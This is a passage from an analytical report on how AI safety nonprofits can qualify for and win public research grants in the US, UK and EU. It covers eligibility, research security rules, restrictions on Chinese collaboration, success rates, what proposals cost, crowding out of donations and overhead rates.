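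UK AISI's earlier Systemic Safety Grants had stricter rules. According to AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Grants*, the project lead had to work for a British organization eligible for UKRI funding, or for a non-academic one that could receive UK subsidies and offer a research environment "of international standing". A foreign nonprofit could supply a co-lead, but overseas partners could receive at most 30% of the grant, or £60,000 of the £200,000 maximum. American AI safety groups therefore could not have led any of the 20 winning projects.

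Small nonprofits have a much harder time qualifying for grants from UKRI itself. UKRI's *Organisational eligibility* page describes two types of status. An organization with standard eligibility can apply to any call whose other criteria it meets. Universities and approved "independent research organisations" usually have this status. Charities usually have non-standard eligibility, which lets them apply only to calls that specifically admit them.

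An independent organization seeking standard eligibility must show that it can run research without a university's help. It must also be not-for-profit, based in the UK and UK-owned, which could exclude the London office of an American nonprofit. UKRI asks for evidence of financial viability, such as three years of audited accounts, and for policies on fraud, bribery and harassment. UKRI says the checks usually take at least 12 weeks, so a group that waits for a suitable funding call before starting them will probably miss the deadline.

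UKRI's list of approved independent research organizations, updated in October 2026, includes none that specializes in AI safety. Organizations on the list include the Alan Turing Institute, Chatham House, RAND Europe and the Royal Shakespeare Company.

Non-standard eligibility is easier to get because a charity can apply for a grant first and complete the checks only if it wins. UKRI asks more questions about awards above £20,000 and the most about those above £200,000, so a British version of the hypothetical nonprofit would face the fullest checks for its £597,000 project.

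*UKRI urged to loosen funding rules for new research bodies* (Times Higher Education, 2026) describes an open letter from the think tank Science Works asking UKRI to change these rules. The signatories, who include the Royal Academy of Engineering and Convergent Research, object to the requirements for three years of accounts and for research income or spending that averages £500,000 a year. They call the combination a "de facto ban on supporting new organisations". The hypothetical nonprofit spends about £1.5 million a year, so the accounts requirement is the more likely obstacle.

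The letter proposes that UKRI treat substantial support from a funder it already trusts as evidence that a new organization is sound. This would help AI safety groups only if UKRI trusted their donors. UKRI replied that it was considering how to support more types of institution but also had to protect taxpayers' money.

NSF routinely accepts applications from nonprofits that are not universities. One computing call, quoted by Granted, admits independent "research laboratories" and similar US organizations that are directly associated with research or education. An AI safety institute with its own research staff should fit that description, but a group that only campaigns would not. Individual calls can set narrower rules. AI Forge, for example, accepts only universities and military academies as leads. According to NSF's *Proposal Preparation Instructions*, an organization that has not held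 an NSF award in the past five years should expect a request for basic information about how it is run.

Horizon Europe participants need an identification code and must prove their legal status before signing a grant agreement. The Commission normally checks financial capacity only for the coordinator, and only when the project requests €500,000 or more. An ordinary partner in the €5 million project discussed earlier would usually avoid the check. If the nonprofit coordinated that project and its accounts looked weak, the Commission could pay the advance in installments or ask the consortium to choose another coordinator.

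### Federal registration and the UK subsidy limit

An American nonprofit must register in SAM.gov, the federal database of organizations seeking awards, before applying for most federal grants. Registration is free and gives the organization a Unique Entity Identifier, which agencies use to track its awards. NSF tells X-Labs applicants to allow up to 10 days to register. The nonprofit must renew its registration every year. A group that will only receive a subaward needs the identifier but not the full registration.

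It makes sense to register long before a suitable call appears. Registering takes little work, and a mismatch between the nonprofit's legal name and its tax records could otherwise delay the application in the week of the deadline.

The UK's *Subsidy Control Act 2022* exempts small subsidies from the usual requirements if an enterprise (an organization that offers goods or services on a market) receives a total of no more than £315,000 of them in the current financial year and the previous two. For a subsidy given in December 2026, the count begins on April 1, 2024.

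The limit generally does not apply to nonprofits, but charitable status alone does not exempt a group. The law firm CMS's *Expert Guide to the UK Subsidy Control Rules* explains that a charity counts as an enterprise to the extent that it engages in economic activity. If a group publishes free research and also sells tests to AI companies, whether the limit applies depends on which activity the grant supports. Separate accounts for the paid work would make this easier to show.

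If the hypothetical nonprofit wanted £597,000 to develop a testing service it planned to sell, that award alone would exceed the limit by £282,000. The Act doesn't prohibit larger subsidies, but the funder would have to meet the usual legal requirements before giving one.

### Why some applicants need a host

Public funders rarely pay a researcher directly, because they want an organization that can sign the agreement, employ the staff, keep the records and repay money if something goes wrong. NSF lists "unaffiliated individuals" among those who cannot submit proposals, and the Systemic Safety Grants required applicants to work for an eligible organization.

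For the Alignment Project, the lead applicant needed an employment contract with the host for the whole length of the award. Universities don't usually employ PhD students, so most could take part only as collaborators. Outside collaborators could be independent consultants, but the host was responsible for paying them and carried the risk if they failed to deliver. UK AISI was willing to match independent researchers with a host.

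A new nonprofit may also need a host because it has no audited accounts to show UKRI, even if it is a legal entity and employs good researchers. It could work under a university, join an established nonprofit's project, or use a fiscal sponsor if the call allows one.

A host may keep part of the grant for administration, apply its own rules on intellectual property, and take weeks to approve a budget. Moving a grant to another institution can also be difficult. UK AISI, for example, says it will end the agreement if a university researcher leaves for another university during the project. A group that expects to become independent soon should ask the funder before applying whether it can take the award with it.

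### US disclosure and training rules

Research security rules are meant to stop foreign governments from using publicly funded research without permission or secretly influencing the people who do it. In the US, many of them come from National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33), which President Trump signed in January 2021. It directed agencies to collect more consistent information about researchers' outside jobs and funding, and to require the largest recipients of federal research funding to have a formal research security program.

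The requirement for a formal program applies only to organizations that receive more than $50 million a year in federal science and engineering support, according to COGR, an association of research institutions. That threshold is 25 times the hypothetical nonprofit's total spending. A small group still has to meet the rules for individual researchers, which Congress expanded in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022.

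NSF's current policies put four main duties on a nonprofit and its senior or key personnel, the people who make a substantial contribution to designing or running the project:

- **Disclosure.** Key personnel list their positions and their other research support, both foreign and domestic. A grant from Coefficient Giving for a researcher's work belongs on the list just as much as money from a foreign university.
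- **Records.** The nonprofit keeps documents that support those disclosures, such as contracts for outside appointments.
- **Training.** Key personnel complete research security training before they apply.
- **Talent programs.** Key personnel cannot belong to a malign foreign talent recruitment program. Broadly, this is a program in which a country of concern offers compensation for activities such as transferring research without permission or hiding a foreign appointment.

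NSF also requires annual disclosure of certain foreign gifts and contracts, but only from universities. The four duties above should take a ten-person nonprofit a few days a year. The most likely mistake is leaving out an unpaid position, such as a visiting post a researcher accepted years ago and forgot. NSF's *Important Notice* on research security lets the agency run risk assessments with analytical tools from December 2, 2025, so it can compare disclosures with other information.

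The CHIPS and Science Act generally allows contact with Chinese scientists through conference talks, publication and open research exchanges, provided a malign talent program does not fund or organize them. NSF has since moved toward a much stricter policy.

### The ban on work with listed organizations

On July 8, 2026, NSF announced its *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities*, which covers organizations on several US government lists. NSF had previously considered such collaborations case by case (Quaggin, 2026, *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions*). It planned to bring in the full ban during fiscal year 2027 (Hsiao, 2026, *US-funded researchers barred from working with blacklisted Chinese entities from 2027*).

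*正听丨NSF涉华实体禁令严重损害中美科技合作* (胡, 2026), a critical commentary for China's state-run Science and Technology Daily, gives the most detailed account of the ban's terms. It describes two restrictions. A grant recipient cannot use NSF money for joint research with a listed organization or any of its employees, and key personnel on an NSF project cannot hold a position at a listed organization or accept research funding from one.

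The lists include hundreds of Chinese companies, universities and laboratories, but omit some well-known institutions. Tsinghua University is not listed, according to 华侨网's *损人不利己！美国NSF推新规，“几乎要全面禁止与中国科学家合作* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of an article in *Science*. The summary also reports that researchers did not know what NSF would count as collaboration, such as whether it would include a conversation at a conference or a joint paper whose authors wrote their parts separately.

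That definition directly affects AI safety groups. In March 2024, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence helped host a meeting of Western and Chinese scientists in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety. A year later, the US Commerce Department put the academy on its Entity List, which restricts exports to the organizations it names. Under the NSF ban, an American nonprofit could not use an NSF grant to write a joint paper with the academy's staff, even if the paper was about preventing loss of control of AI.

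The nonprofit could probably still do that work with donors' money, because the ban on joint research applies to NSF-funded projects. It should keep the two projects separate in its budget and staff time records, and get NSF's view in writing if they share people or ideas.

The policy was still under dispute in December 2026. *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions* (McKenzie, 2026) reported that NSF had dropped some of its most controversial grantmaking proposals but still faced calls to revise its research security policies. A separate proposal from the White House budget office would extend limits on foreign collaboration to federal grants generally, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). An applicant should therefore check the terms of its own award rather than rely on the July announcement.

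### The strict rules for X-Labs

NSF's X-Labs program bars citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from serving as key personnel on any team, and the solicitation makes no exception for US permanent residents. The program also excludes listed organizations and those that the four governments own, control or direct.

The citizenship rule does not explicitly exclude junior researchers, but a small nonprofit can't get around it by changing a job title. Someone who sets the technical direction is a key person whatever their title, and making a false statement to NSF could have much worse consequences for the nonprofit than losing the award.

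X-Labs is stricter on this point than US export law, which generally treats permanent residents like citizens. A Chinese citizen with a green card could therefore work on some export-controlled defense projects but could not lead an X-Lab, even one on a topic with no military use.

### Limits in the EU and the UK

EU rules mostly depend on where an organization is based and who controls it. Horizon Europe bars organizations established in China from taking part in innovation actions (projects that test technology close to market), even as unpaid partners or subcontractors. They have usually had to fund their own participation in other types of project, and the Commission can exclude them from any topic it considers important to the EU's security or strategic interests.

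These rules don't normally stop a nonprofit in Berlin from employing a Chinese citizen on its project. European Research Council grants are open to researchers of any nationality. Projects that handle classified information are an exception, because staff may need security clearance.

An American nonprofit that sets up a European branch could have more trouble with the rules on control. Some restricted topics exclude organizations based in the EU but controlled from an ineligible country. A branch whose parent appoints its board might fail that test, so it should read the topic's conditions before joining a consortium.

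The UK relies more on checks by funders and lead organizations. UK AISI did not restrict Alignment Project applicants by nationality, and researchers could work in any country if they passed due diligence and anti-money-laundering checks. In the Systemic Safety Grants, the British lead organization had to check its overseas partners and sign suitable collaboration agreements with them. It did not have to send evidence of those checks with the application, but UKRI could review the grant later.

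A sensible check for a nonprofit with no compliance staff would cover who owns the partner, whether it has military links, who else funds the work and what data the two sides will share. Immigration rules can also cause delays. A Chinese researcher who needs a UK visa for some advanced technical work may first need clearance under the government's Academic Technology Approval Scheme.

### A Chinese citizen as lead researcher

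Suppose the nonprofit is an American charity whose lead researcher is a Chinese citizen. The researcher has the right to work in the US and has no job, funding or talent program membership in China.

| Scheme | Could the researcher lead the work? | Main condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alignment Project | Yes, but it is closed | Employment contract with the nonprofit |
| Ordinary NSF grant | Yes, if nonprofits can apply | Disclosures, training and no barred ties |
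| NSF X-Labs | No | Chinese citizens cannot be key personnel |
| DARPA fundamental research | Often | DARPA reviews foreign ties |
| DARPA export-controlled work | Usually not on a temporary visa | An export license or permanent residence |
| Horizon Europe | Yes, but usually without EU money | The nonprofit's country, not the researcher's nationality |

Of the schemes in the table, only X-Labs bars the researcher from leading a project because of citizenship alone. But the Alignment Project, which has the least restrictive rules, is not taking applications, and Horizon Europe would rarely fund an American group. An ordinary NSF grant is therefore the most realistic choice in December 2026, apart from a subaward on defense research that the team can publish.

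If the nonprofit moved to Berlin, it could receive Horizon Europe money with the same person in charge. If it moved to London, it could join most Horizon projects and apply to UKRI calls that admit charities.

The nonprofit could still apply to X-Labs if another scientist actually led the project, and use donors' money to pay the Chinese researcher for other work. But a group of ten may have nobody else who can lead it. Not applying would mean giving up a chance at up to $1.5 million in the first phase. Replacing the researcher would be much worse, because the nonprofit might never receive the grant and would have lost the person most able to win the next one.

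It might also be illegal. US law bars employers with at least four staff from some kinds of discrimination based on citizenship or national origin. The law makes an exception where another law or a government contract requires a citizenship limit, but that exception would not justify refusing to hire Chinese citizens for unrelated jobs in case the nonprofit later applied to X-Labs. A nonprofit considering such limits should talk to an employment lawyer before it changes anyone's role.

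A change in the researcher's outside ties could matter more than citizenship. The NSF ban as announced would bar the researcher, or an American colleague, from a key role on an ordinary NSF grant too if they accepted a part-time post at a listed Chinese university. The nonprofit should ask key staff to report outside positions before accepting them, which would also help keep its disclosures accurate.

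### The case for the rules and the case against

NSF says it wants projects "free of malign foreign interference and misappropriation". Because public money pays for the research, the government has good reason to ask whether a researcher also has obligations to another state. Supporters of stricter limits add that Chinese law requires citizens to assist the country's intelligence services, and that officials can pressure relatives who still live in China. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, praised the NSF ban and urged other agencies to copy it.

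Some AI safety work makes this case stronger. A nonprofit may have early access to an unreleased model, or hold tests that reveal how to get dangerous biological information from one, and a hostile government would want both. Groups that urge AI companies to protect their models from theft would also be inconsistent if they objected to every security check on their own staff.

Many scientists think the new limits will do more harm than good. The Stanford physicist Peter Michelson told *Science* that the NSF policy would only damage American research, according to 华侨网's summary. Denis Simon, a former senior administrator at Duke Kunshan University in China, feared that politicians would keep adding institutions to the lists. China Daily's *Proposed US rule triggers fears of research decoupling* (2026) reports that critics of the wider government proposal expect a "near-complete decoupling"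 of American and Chinese scientists.

China's state media have an obvious interest in opposing the ban, but the Science and Technology Daily commentary makes a good point about the lists. Officials created them to control exports, military purchasing and telecom equipment, and US export law generally doesn't cover published basic research. An organization's place on a list is therefore weak evidence that a joint paper with one of its mathematicians would be dangerous. The commentary also cites a Quincy Institute report, which found that joint US-Chinese papers fell by 20% between 2017 and 2024 without slowing the rise of Chinese science. That finding is a reason to doubt that the restrictions hold China back overall, though it doesn't show that they failed to protect particular secrets.

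AI safety researchers have another reason to worry about the limits. If an advanced AI system could escape human control, the US would benefit if Chinese developers knew how to prevent that. A method for detecting deception in a model does more good if both countries use it. However, some safety methods also make models more useful and could help a competitor.

The disclosure rules seem worth the modest burden they impose. The citizenship ban is much harder to defend for research that the team will publish anyway, since it excludes people with no suspicious ties and keeps little secret. It makes more sense for confidential tests of dangerous capabilities, though even there, vetting individuals would be more precise than excluding them by citizenship.

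## What proposals cost, how often they succeed, and what a win does to other income

A nonprofit eligible for a scheme still has to decide whether applying is worth the staff time. Most applications to public research funders fail, and the nonprofit pays for the failed ones with donors' money. If it wins a grant, donors may respond by giving less.

### Success rates

| Scheme | Applications | Awards | Success rate |
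| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alignment Project, first round | 800+ | 60 | 7.5% at most |
| Systemic Safety Grants | 300+ | 20 | Under 7% |
| NSF, all fields, fiscal year 2025 | 43,532 | 8,377 | 19% |
| UKRI standard grants in engineering and physical sciences | no figure | no figure | 26% |
| Horizon Europe, all calls, 2021–2025 | 148,884 | 21,329 | 14% |
| Horizon Europe AI, digital and data calls, 2026 | no figure | no figure | About 5% |

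The 5% figure is an estimate from Science|Business' *We crunched the numbers for Horizon’s Cluster 4 digital calls in 2026*. At that rate, the part of Horizon Europe closest to AI safety is one of the hardest to win funding from. NSF's rate, calculated from its published totals, averages every field from astronomy to education, so the rate for a particular AI program could be much higher or lower.

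Funders also count applications at different points. The Alignment Project's 800 applications were short expressions of interest. UK AISI invited 101 of those applicants to write a full proposal, and 59% of them won, so an applicant who got that far had better odds than in any other scheme in the table. For the Systemic Safety Grants, UK AISI describes a single application stage. Reviewers shortlisted 82 applications, and about a quarter of those succeeded. UK AISI says the Challenge Fund drew more than a hundred applications in its first three months but doesn't give the number of awards.

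The Commission could not afford about 70% of the Horizon Europe proposals that scored high enough for funding, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission publishes report on Research and Technological Development Activities in 2025* (2026). If 14% of all proposals win funding and these are 30% of those that scored high enough, nearly half of all proposals meet the quality threshold. The success rate may be falling, since Science|Business (2025) put it at 12% for 2025, based on about a third of that year's calls.

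Average rates are probably too optimistic for a nonprofit that has never held a government grant. Von Hippel and von Hippel (2015), in *To Apply or Not to Apply*, surveyed 195 American astronomers and psychologists who had applied to NSF, NASA or the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. Fifty of them had applied both in 2009–2011 and in 2012. Of the 35 who had won something in the earlier period, 17 won again in 2012, compared with only one of the other 15. The numbers are very small, and better researchers would win more often in both periods anyway. Still, the survey suggests that when the overall success rate is 20%, applicants without a current grant succeed closer to 12% of the time. At that rate, a nonprofit that applied once a year would have a 68% chance of winning nothing in three years.

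### How long a proposal takes

Most of the evidence comes from university researchers. *On the time spent preparing grant proposals* (Herbert and colleagues, 2013) surveyed people who had applied in March 2012 to Australia's main public funder of health research. *Study on the proposal evaluation system for the EU R&I framework programme* (Rodriguez-Rincon, Feijao and colleagues, 2022) covered Horizon 2020, the EU program before Horizon Europe. *Can't We Do Better?* (Schweiger, 2023) surveyed Austrian energy researchers and companies. The most recent British figures are from *The costs and benefits of research grant funding peer review* (Pollitt, Taylor and colleagues, 2026), which studied four schemes run by two parts of UKRI.

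| Applicants surveyed | What the figure covers | Time per proposal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 195 US academics | Lead and other investigators | 171 hours, or about 21 days |
| 285 Australian health researchers | Average per proposal | 34 days |
| 5,369 Horizon 2020 applicants | Lead applicant's estimate for all partners | 25–47 days |
| Austrian energy researchers and companies | A new proposal | About 50 days |
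| 448 UK applicants | Median for the lead investigator alone | 25 days |

These figures are people's own recollections, and in the UK survey only 9% of the applicants asked about preparing a proposal replied. Someone who has just spent a month on a failed application may be more likely to reply than someone who wrote one in a week. But all five surveys' figures for a full proposal are at least 20 days.

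Smaller schemes can be much quicker. *Streamlined research funding using short proposals and accelerated peer review* reports an average of about seven days per application for an Australian health services research scheme with awards of roughly A$70,000.

A ten-person nonprofit might save some time because it has no university bureaucracy to satisfy. In the UK survey, budgets and internal approval took 9% of applicants' time. But inexperience probably adds more time than that saves. UK applicants who had submitted no more than three proposals in three years spent a median of 21 days on one, compared with 13 days for the most experienced group. *Reforming competitive global public health funding* similarly notes that small and new organizations have to learn each funder's rules before they can write anything.

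Spending more time on a proposal doesn't seem to improve its chances much. Von Hippel and von Hippel found no relationship between the hours spent on a proposal and whether it won, although researchers who submitted more proposals won more money. In the UK data, Pollitt and colleagues found that funded applicants had spent slightly fewer days than rejected ones, after adjusting for experience and other differences. Neither result shows that a nonprofit could halve its effort without harm, because strong groups may write faster. But both suggest that a third week of redrafting is a poor use of a senior researcher's time.

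Some of the time spent on a proposal is still useful. About 80% of the UK applicants said that writing the proposal improved their thinking, and 85% said it helped them find collaborators. A nonprofit can also send much of the same research plan to ARIA or a private donor, though it will have to rewrite the budget and the case for funding.

### The cost of one award

The following calculation estimates how much time all applicants together spend for each award a funder makes. It rests on three assumptions:

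- An expression of interest takes three working days.
- A full proposal takes 15 working days.
- A day of staff time costs $800, which is the hypothetical nonprofit's $200,000 a year per employee divided by 250 working days.

The Alignment Project received 800 expressions of interest and 101 full proposals for 60 awards, or about 13.3 expressions of interest and 1.7 full proposals per award. For each award, applicants spent 40 days on expressions of interest and 25 days on full proposals, a total of about 65 days, or $52,000. If every applicant had written a full proposal at the start, the total would have been 200 days, or $160,000.

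| Scheme | Applicants' days per award | Cost per award | Size of award |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alignment Project | 65 | $52,000 | About $600,000 on average |
| The same odds with one stage | 200 | $160,000 | About $600,000 on average |
| Systemic Safety Grants | 225 | $180,000 | Up to $268,000 |
| NSF, all fields | 78 | $62,000 | About $260,000 on average |
| Horizon Europe AI and digital calls | 300 | $240,000 | $5.75 million for the earlier ten-partner example |

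The figure for NSF's average award comes from Monmouth University. On these assumptions, applicants for the Systemic Safety Grants spent at least two-thirds as much as the winners could receive. That is probably an overestimate, because people are unlikely to spend three weeks on a request for £200,000. At seven days per application, the cost per award falls to $84,000, still almost a third of the largest award.

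The estimate above for the Alignment Project may assume too little applicant time. Horizon 2020 applicants spent about 16 days on the first stage of a two-stage competition and then 23 to 28 days on the full proposal. If Alignment Project applicants had spent 16 and 25 days, the cost per award would have been about $204,000, almost four times the estimate above. The two-stage process would still have saved some work, because the Alignment Project rejected 87% of applicants at the first stage. Rodriguez-Rincon and colleagues calculate that two stages reduce applicants' total effort only if the funder rejects at least 75–80% of them at the first stage. Horizon 2020 rejected about 40%.

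The UK study used a similar method and reached an intermediate figure of 13% of the value of each grant. An average application cost about £24,400 in applicants' and reviewers' time, or 3% of the money requested, and 23% of applications succeeded. Applicants bore 89% of the cost. The $52,000 estimate for the Alignment Project is about 9% of its average award, so it is at least plausible.

A single nonprofit would spend much less than the cost per award. An expression of interest would cost it $2,400, with a one-in-eight chance of being invited to submit a full proposal. The full proposal would cost another $12,000, with a better than even chance of success. Both steps are worth taking for an $800,000 project. At a one-stage scheme with a 7% success rate and a maximum award of $268,000, a $12,000 proposal would bring in about $19,000 on average, all of it tied to new work. That is a poor return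 unless the nonprofit can reuse the proposal or badly wants the connection with the funder.

Horizon Europe is harder to judge because partners share the work. Science|Business reports that 44% of applicants told the Commission's evaluators that their costs were disproportionate. That may well be true for a coordinator, but if an ordinary partner could do its part in five days, it would spend $4,000 for a 5% chance at the €500,000 share (about $575,000) in the earlier example. The hypothetical nonprofit could afford a few such attempts a year, as long as its budget didn't depend on winning one.

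### Why competition drives up effort

An obvious way to reduce these costs is to shorten the application form. Gross and Bergstrom (2019), in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, explain why this may fail. In their model, each applicant has a project of scientific value *v* and chooses how strong a proposal, *x*, to write. The applicant picks the strength that gives the largest value of:

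(*v*₀ + *v*) × *η*(*x*) − (1 − *k*) × *c*(*v*, *x*)

Here *v*₀ is any private reward for winning, such as prestige, and *η*(*x*) is the chance that a proposal of strength *x* wins. The applicant gives up *c*(*v*, *x*) of research to write the proposal, and recovers a fraction *k* of that loss because writing it clarifies their ideas. Strong proposals are easier to write about good projects, which is why funders can learn about a project's quality from its proposal.

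In the simplest case, reviewers rank proposals perfectly and nobody cares about prestige. Suppose the grant is worth $100,000 to the group with the weakest winning project. If a winning proposal cost only $40,000 to write, the group just below would gain by spending slightly more and taking its place. Groups therefore spend more on their proposals until the weakest winner spends about $100,000 and gains nothing overall. Groups with better projects need an equally strong proposal, but it costs them less to write and the grant is worth more to them, so they still come out ahead.

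When a funder can support only a tiny share of applicants, all the winning projects are about as good as the weakest one. Almost no winner gains more from the grant than they put into applying, and the total effort put into proposals approaches the value of the funded research. Private rewards for winning make this worse, because applicants work harder for them without improving the science. At low success rates, the effort put into proposals can then exceed the value of the research.

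Financial independence is a private reward of this kind. A nonprofit that wants a government grant mainly to rely less on Coefficient Giving has a reason to put more effort into the proposal than the project would justify, and so do rivals with the same aim.

Real reviewers make mistakes. Applicants gain little from perfecting a proposal if reviewers can't distinguish the best from the very good, so the model predicts less wasted effort than it would if reviewers made no mistakes. A lottery among good proposals would reduce waste further, but the funded projects would be slightly weaker on average. The Swiss National Science Foundation tried a limited lottery for one fellowship scheme and used it to decide only eight of 134 applications.

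Gross and Bergstrom chose their numbers for illustration rather than taking them from data, and the UK estimate of 13% suggests that ordinary competitions are far from the worst case. The comparison is loose because the UK study measured money and the model measures scientific value. The model also describes long-running competitions in which applicants have learned what it takes to win, and applicants to the Alignment Project's first round did not have that experience.

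Simplifying an application process does not always reduce applicants' work. In 2012, two of NSF's biology divisions replaced a twice-yearly competition with a yearly two-stage one, but the change did not meaningfully reduce applicants' total work. In 2014, Australia's health research funder halved the length of its application form, and researchers spent more time on it. If effort depends on the size of the prize, applicants to a two-stage scheme may spend the time they save on the second stage. The $108,000 per award that the Alignment Project's design appears to save is therefore best treated as an upper estimate.

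### More applications, some of them written by AI

Competition has become tougher since ChatGPT appeared. Applications to 12 funders in several countries rose by an average of 57% between 2022 and 2025, according to a study reported in Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026). Applications for the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships rose by 142%. In early 2026, a new scheme from the European Innovation Council, the part of Horizon Europe that funds risky technology, drew 709 proposals for 20 grants, according to Science|Business.

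AI is a likely cause, but the evidence is circumstantial. Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon, who wrote the study, say they can't yet determine whether or how AI use is responsible, and Science|Business notes that other factors are also at work. The evidence that applicants use AI is stronger. *LLM-assisted proposal writing in competitive R&D funding* (2026), a working paper from the European Commission's research center, found signs of AI-modified text in about 40% of the abstracts that companies submitted to Horizon Europe by the end of 2024.

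Whether AI helps applicants win is less clear. SwissCore's *Impact of the use of LLMs in proposal writing* reports that the companies in that paper gained no clear funding advantage and that small, less productive firms used AI most. In the US, the Northwestern Innovation Institute checked proposals from two universities against public award records and found that NIH proposals with more AI involvement were more likely to win. Neither result proves much about cause, since early adopters of AI may differ from other applicants in other ways.

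AI could save a nonprofit with no grant writer much of the 15 days, but every rival has the same help. If AI cut the time for each proposal by a third while applications rose by 57% and the number of awards stayed the same, applicants would spend about 5% more time per award than before. Rees expects AI agents to write and submit whole applications, so that "the marginal cost of producing an application falls to zero", as he told Times Higher Education. Funders would then learn very little about a group from how well its proposal was written.

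In July 2025, NIH made applications ineligible if AI had substantially developed them, a rule that Rees and Wilsdon call impossible to enforce. NIH also limits each scientist to six applications a year because of concerns about AI, according to the news aggregator FeedBagel. A ten-person group would never reach that limit. In April 2026, a researcher posting as tomstafford (2026) pointed to new measures to manage demand at the European Research Council and the Swiss National Science Foundation. RVO's *Horizon Europe & Eureka*, from Dutch government advisers, is milder and tells applicants to check their sources and state that they used AI. A nonprofit in a consortium should also ask whether its partners used AI, because undisclosed AI text in their sections could embarrass everyone.

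Rees and Wilsdon want funders to rely less on written proposals and more on a team's record, including its publications and current research. That could help a group such as Redwood Research, whose work is easy to find. A two-year-old nonprofit that publishes mostly blog posts would probably do worse than it does now.

### Whether a grant drives away donations

A $600,000 grant adds less than $600,000 to a nonprofit's income if its donors then give less. Economists call this crowding out. Donors may decide that the organization no longer needs them, or the organization may put less effort into fundraising.

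In *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?*, Andreoni and Payne (2011) used tax returns from more than 8,000 American charities to separate these effects. They found that a government grant reduced private donations by about 75% of its value, almost entirely because charities did less fundraising. If the hypothetical nonprofit followed that pattern, a $600,000 award would reduce its donations by $450,000 and increase its total income by only $150,000.

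Other studies differ on the size of the effect, and even its direction. In the meta-analysis *Government Support and Charitable Donations* (De Wit and Bekkers, 2017), about two-thirds of the estimates showed donations falling when government support rose, and the rest showed them rising. On average, an extra dollar of government money reduced donations by 64 cents in experiments but increased them by about six cents in studies of real-world giving. A grant could plausibly increase donations by signaling quality, since officials and reviewers have already checked the recipient.

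These averages come mostly from charities with many donors, and AI safety nonprofits have few. A charity that mails 50,000 appeals can save money by mailing fewer after it wins a grant, but a nonprofit that gets 70% of its income from one foundation has no such campaign to cut. Its fundraising consists largely of its director's conversations and proposals, so a grant would most likely reduce it by taking up the director's time. A director who spends three weeks on a government proposal and then has months of reporting could easily approach one fewer new donor.

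The direct effect on donors could be stronger than Andreoni and Payne found. Many small donors never learn that a charity has won a grant, but a professional grantmaker reads the budget and will notice that the government now pays for part of it. The experiments, where participants typically know what the government gives, may be the better guide here. Coefficient Giving, which wants more funders in the field, might reasonably reduce its support for a nonprofit that had found another funder and give the money to a group that hadn't. That would help the field, but the nonprofit would have no more money than before.

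How much this matters depends on why the nonprofit applied. A 75% loss would defeat most of the purpose if it wanted to grow, but some displacement was part of the goal if it wanted to depend less on one donor. If the main donor cut its $1.4 million by $450,000, its share of the nonprofit's income would fall from 70% to 44%. The earlier estimates of how long the reserve would last assumed complete displacement.

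A donor that has moved its money elsewhere may take months to restore it after the grant ends, or may never do so. If the main donor had withdrawn the full $600,000 and took six months to restore it after a one-year award, the nonprofit would be short by $300,000, or 60% of its reserve. Before applying, the nonprofit should therefore ask the donor how a win would affect the next donation, and try to get a commitment that lasts beyond the award.

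## Overhead: how much of the shared cost a grant repays

A government grant often repays only part of the shared costs that support a project. A grant for the hypothetical nonprofit's $600,000 of direct costs could repay between $60,000 and all $200,000 of its shared costs, depending on the funder and on how the nonprofit classifies its spending.

### How to calculate a rate

An organization's overhead rate depends on which direct costs count toward the base:

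overhead rate = shared costs ÷ direct costs in the base

The nonprofit's 33% rate assumes a base that includes every direct cost.

US agencies normally use a smaller base called modified total direct costs. According to the Congressional Research Service's *NIH Indirect Costs Policy for Research Grants* (2026), this base excludes equipment, capital spending, rental costs, tuition support and the part of each subaward above $50,000, among other things. If $100,000 of the $600,000 buys servers and $150,000 goes to a university as a subaward, the base falls to $400,000, and a 15% rate pays $60,000 instead of $90,000. Cloud computing isn't listed as an exclusion, but rental costs are, so a group with a large cloud bill may need to ask the agency how to treat it.

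A smaller base also makes an organization's rate look higher. If the nonprofit had to exclude $300,000 of its $1.5 million in direct costs, its rate would be 42%, even though its shared costs were the same. This is one reason US universities' rates sound high. A study of 354 institutions with NIH funding, cited by the Congressional Research Service, found negotiated rates averaged 58%, but the effective rate, after exclusions, averaged 42%.

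### The two US routes

A nonprofit that has never negotiated a rate can charge the de minimis rate of up to 15%. Under the federal cost rules (eCFR, *Cost Principles*), the nonprofit needs no documents to justify this rate and can use it indefinitely, but must apply it to all its federal awards. At 15% of the full $600,000, the nonprofit would recover $90,000 and have to find $110,000 elsewhere.

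The rate also applies to subawards, and a university that leads a project generally can't insist on a lower one. A $300,000 subaward at 15% consists of about $261,000 in direct costs and $39,000 in overhead. The nonprofit's true overhead on that much work is $87,000, so it would be $48,000 short.

MIT's *De Minimis Rate for Subawards* reports that NIH went back to a 10% de minimis rate on April 20, 2026. Congress had told NIH to keep its overhead rules as they stood in 2017, which protected universities' negotiated rates, but NIH concluded that this also barred it from using the newer 15% de minimis rate. NIH is not a major funder of AI safety, but the change could affect a group that studies biological risks.

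Nonprofits can't use the de minimis rate on cost-reimbursement contracts they sign directly with the federal government under its procurement rules. DARPA may choose such a contract, and the nonprofit would then have to establish its actual rate.

The nonprofit can instead document its shared costs and negotiate a rate with one agency, which other agencies must normally accept. A rate of 33% would repay the whole $200,000, but the nonprofit would probably get less, because the government generally doesn't pay for fundraising. The calculation moves fundraising salaries into the base and assigns them a share of the rent and management costs. If $100,000 of the nonprofit's shared costs were fundraising salaries, its rate would be $400,000 ÷ $1,600,000, or 25%, and the grant would repay $150,000.

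Many small nonprofits can't negotiate an overhead rate yet. NSF negotiates only with American organizations that get most of their direct federal funding from NSF, and it tells new applicants without a rate to budget 15% in most cases. A group that receives only subawards has to negotiate its rate with the lead organization. Foreign groups without a US rate can charge NSF no more than 15%.

An organization that qualifies must send NSF its first rate proposal within three months of an award's start date, then a new one within six months of the end of each fiscal year. A senior officer must certify the figures. This is hardly worth doing for a one-year award, since NSF would have set the budget at 15% and the nonprofit would have spent much of the money before the two agreed on a rate. But a group that expects several years of federal grants could easily pay for an accountant's help with an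 extra $60,000 a year.

### British and European rates

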